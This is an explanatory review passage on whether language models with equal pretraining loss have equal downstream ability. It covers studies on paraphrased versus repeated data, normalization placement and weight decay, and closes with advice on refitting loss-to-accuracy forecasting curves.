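In an invented example, the validation text is 90% English and 10% code. One model has a loss of 3.00 on English and 1.50 on code, and another has 2.95 and 1.95. Both average 2.85, but the first is much better at predicting code. Equal loss implies equal ability only if different models tend to divide their improvement between kinds of text in the same way. Three papers from 2026 provide evidence on whether they do.

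*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* examined what happens when developers run out of new text. The study trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of a single corpus, Dolma-3. It extended the samples either by repeating them, for dozens of passes in some runs, or by having a small language model paraphrase the documents as questions, FAQs, tables and mathematical or encyclopedic text.

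At 20 training tokens per parameter, paraphrasing could lower the loss more than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition could lower it more above about 190 million. But models trained with either strategy followed the same curve from validation loss to loss on benchmark answers, described in the previous section. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and RACE, also followed one curve. Paraphrasing or repeating data therefore moved models along the loss-to-loss curve without noticeably shifting it.

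This result is somewhat stronger than one for repetition alone, since paraphrasing changes the style of the training text. But the paraphrases kept the content of the original documents, and the models also trained on the originals, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a different corpus. The researchers also judged the agreement from plots, so they could have missed small differences between the strategies.

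In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use "perplexity-capability correspondence" to mean that models with equal loss have equal ability, and they test this with two kinds of transformer. Pre-norm models rescale activations before each layer's main operation, and post-norm models rescale them afterwards. The researchers trained hundreds of models of each kind on FineWeb-Edu, with 4 to 134 million parameters and randomly chosen settings.

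On tasks such as ARC-Easy, accuracy at a given loss followed the same trend for both kinds of model, even though post-norm models were harder to tune. The trend differed between tasks and could be irregular, so accuracy is not easy to forecast from loss. Models this small also score near chance on many benchmarks, where equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability. Lourie and colleagues state that changing the training data breaks the correspondence between loss and accuracy, so they limit their method to research that improves the model while keeping the data fixed.

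### Weight decay and what happens after fine-tuning

The clearest exception appears when models are trained further. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step and is usually set to 0.1. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

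Results for a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter show the problem. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning is an average over HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and both ARC benchmarks.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Validation loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | 1 |
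| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | 2 |

Of the three models, the one with the lowest pretraining loss was the most accurate before fine-tuning but the weakest at reasoning afterwards.

Han and colleagues call a model more plastic when it learns better from further training. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining weight decay of 1.0 gave the best scores after fine-tuning in all four groups, although the lowest pretraining loss came at 0.5 or 0.6 in three groups and at 1.0 in the fourth. Higher weight decay kept its advantage when the researchers varied the learning rate in pretraining and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

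It is less certain why higher weight decay helps. Models trained with it overfitted their training data less, and a simple classifier could more easily read a text's topic or sentiment from their internal representations. The researchers point out that these are correlations. Only four of their models were trained on 140 tokens per parameter, and the results may not extend to larger models or to reinforcement learning.

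These findings don't contradict those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tested weight decay only at 0.1 and 0.033 and never fine-tuned their models. On the same data, pretraining loss can predict a base model's current abilities well but be a poor predictor of what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

Models with equal pretraining loss can also differ in downstream performance when they have almost nothing left to learn from their training data. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) used text from artificial sources, such as a probabilistic grammar, whose true probabilities the researchers knew, so they could subtract the text's entropy from the loss to measure the remaining divergence. After this divergence had levelled off, larger models still did better on several downstream tasks at the same pretraining loss. Models trained on real text are usually further from the lowest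 achievable loss, so the effect may be smaller for them.

### When to refit the curve

A forecaster who changes the training data has to refit the train-to-test curve, because a new mix changes the mismatch with the benchmark, and therefore the floor, and can also change K and κ. The mapping from task loss to accuracy may need refitting too, since the BETR experiments required a separate sigmoid for each dataset.

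Reusing an old curve after the training data changes could cause a large error in the accuracy forecast. The average gap between curves for different training data was 0.11 bits per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the MMLU sigmoid has a slope of about 0.8 at the predicted loss, so an error of 0.11 in the task loss would change the accuracy forecast by about 9 percentage points. A gap of 0.01, typical of the other changes, would change it by less than 1 point. These estimates are rough because the gaps come from much smaller models and are averaged over benchmarks.

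If the data stays the same and only the architecture, size or optimizer settings change, the old curve is a reasonable starting point. The developer can check it by plotting a few checkpoints of the new model against it, separately for each benchmark. The results for tied embeddings and ARC-Easy are good reasons to do this check.

The same check is less reliable for a new data mix. Small models have high losses, and two curves that nearly coincide at high loss can still level off at different values. It is safer to train small models of several sizes on the new mix and fit a new curve. The final stage of pretraining also counts as a change of data if it uses a different mix, as annealing often does. If the model will be fine-tuned, the forecaster also needs scores from small models fine-tuned in the same way, because the pretraining curve can't show how well a model will adapt.
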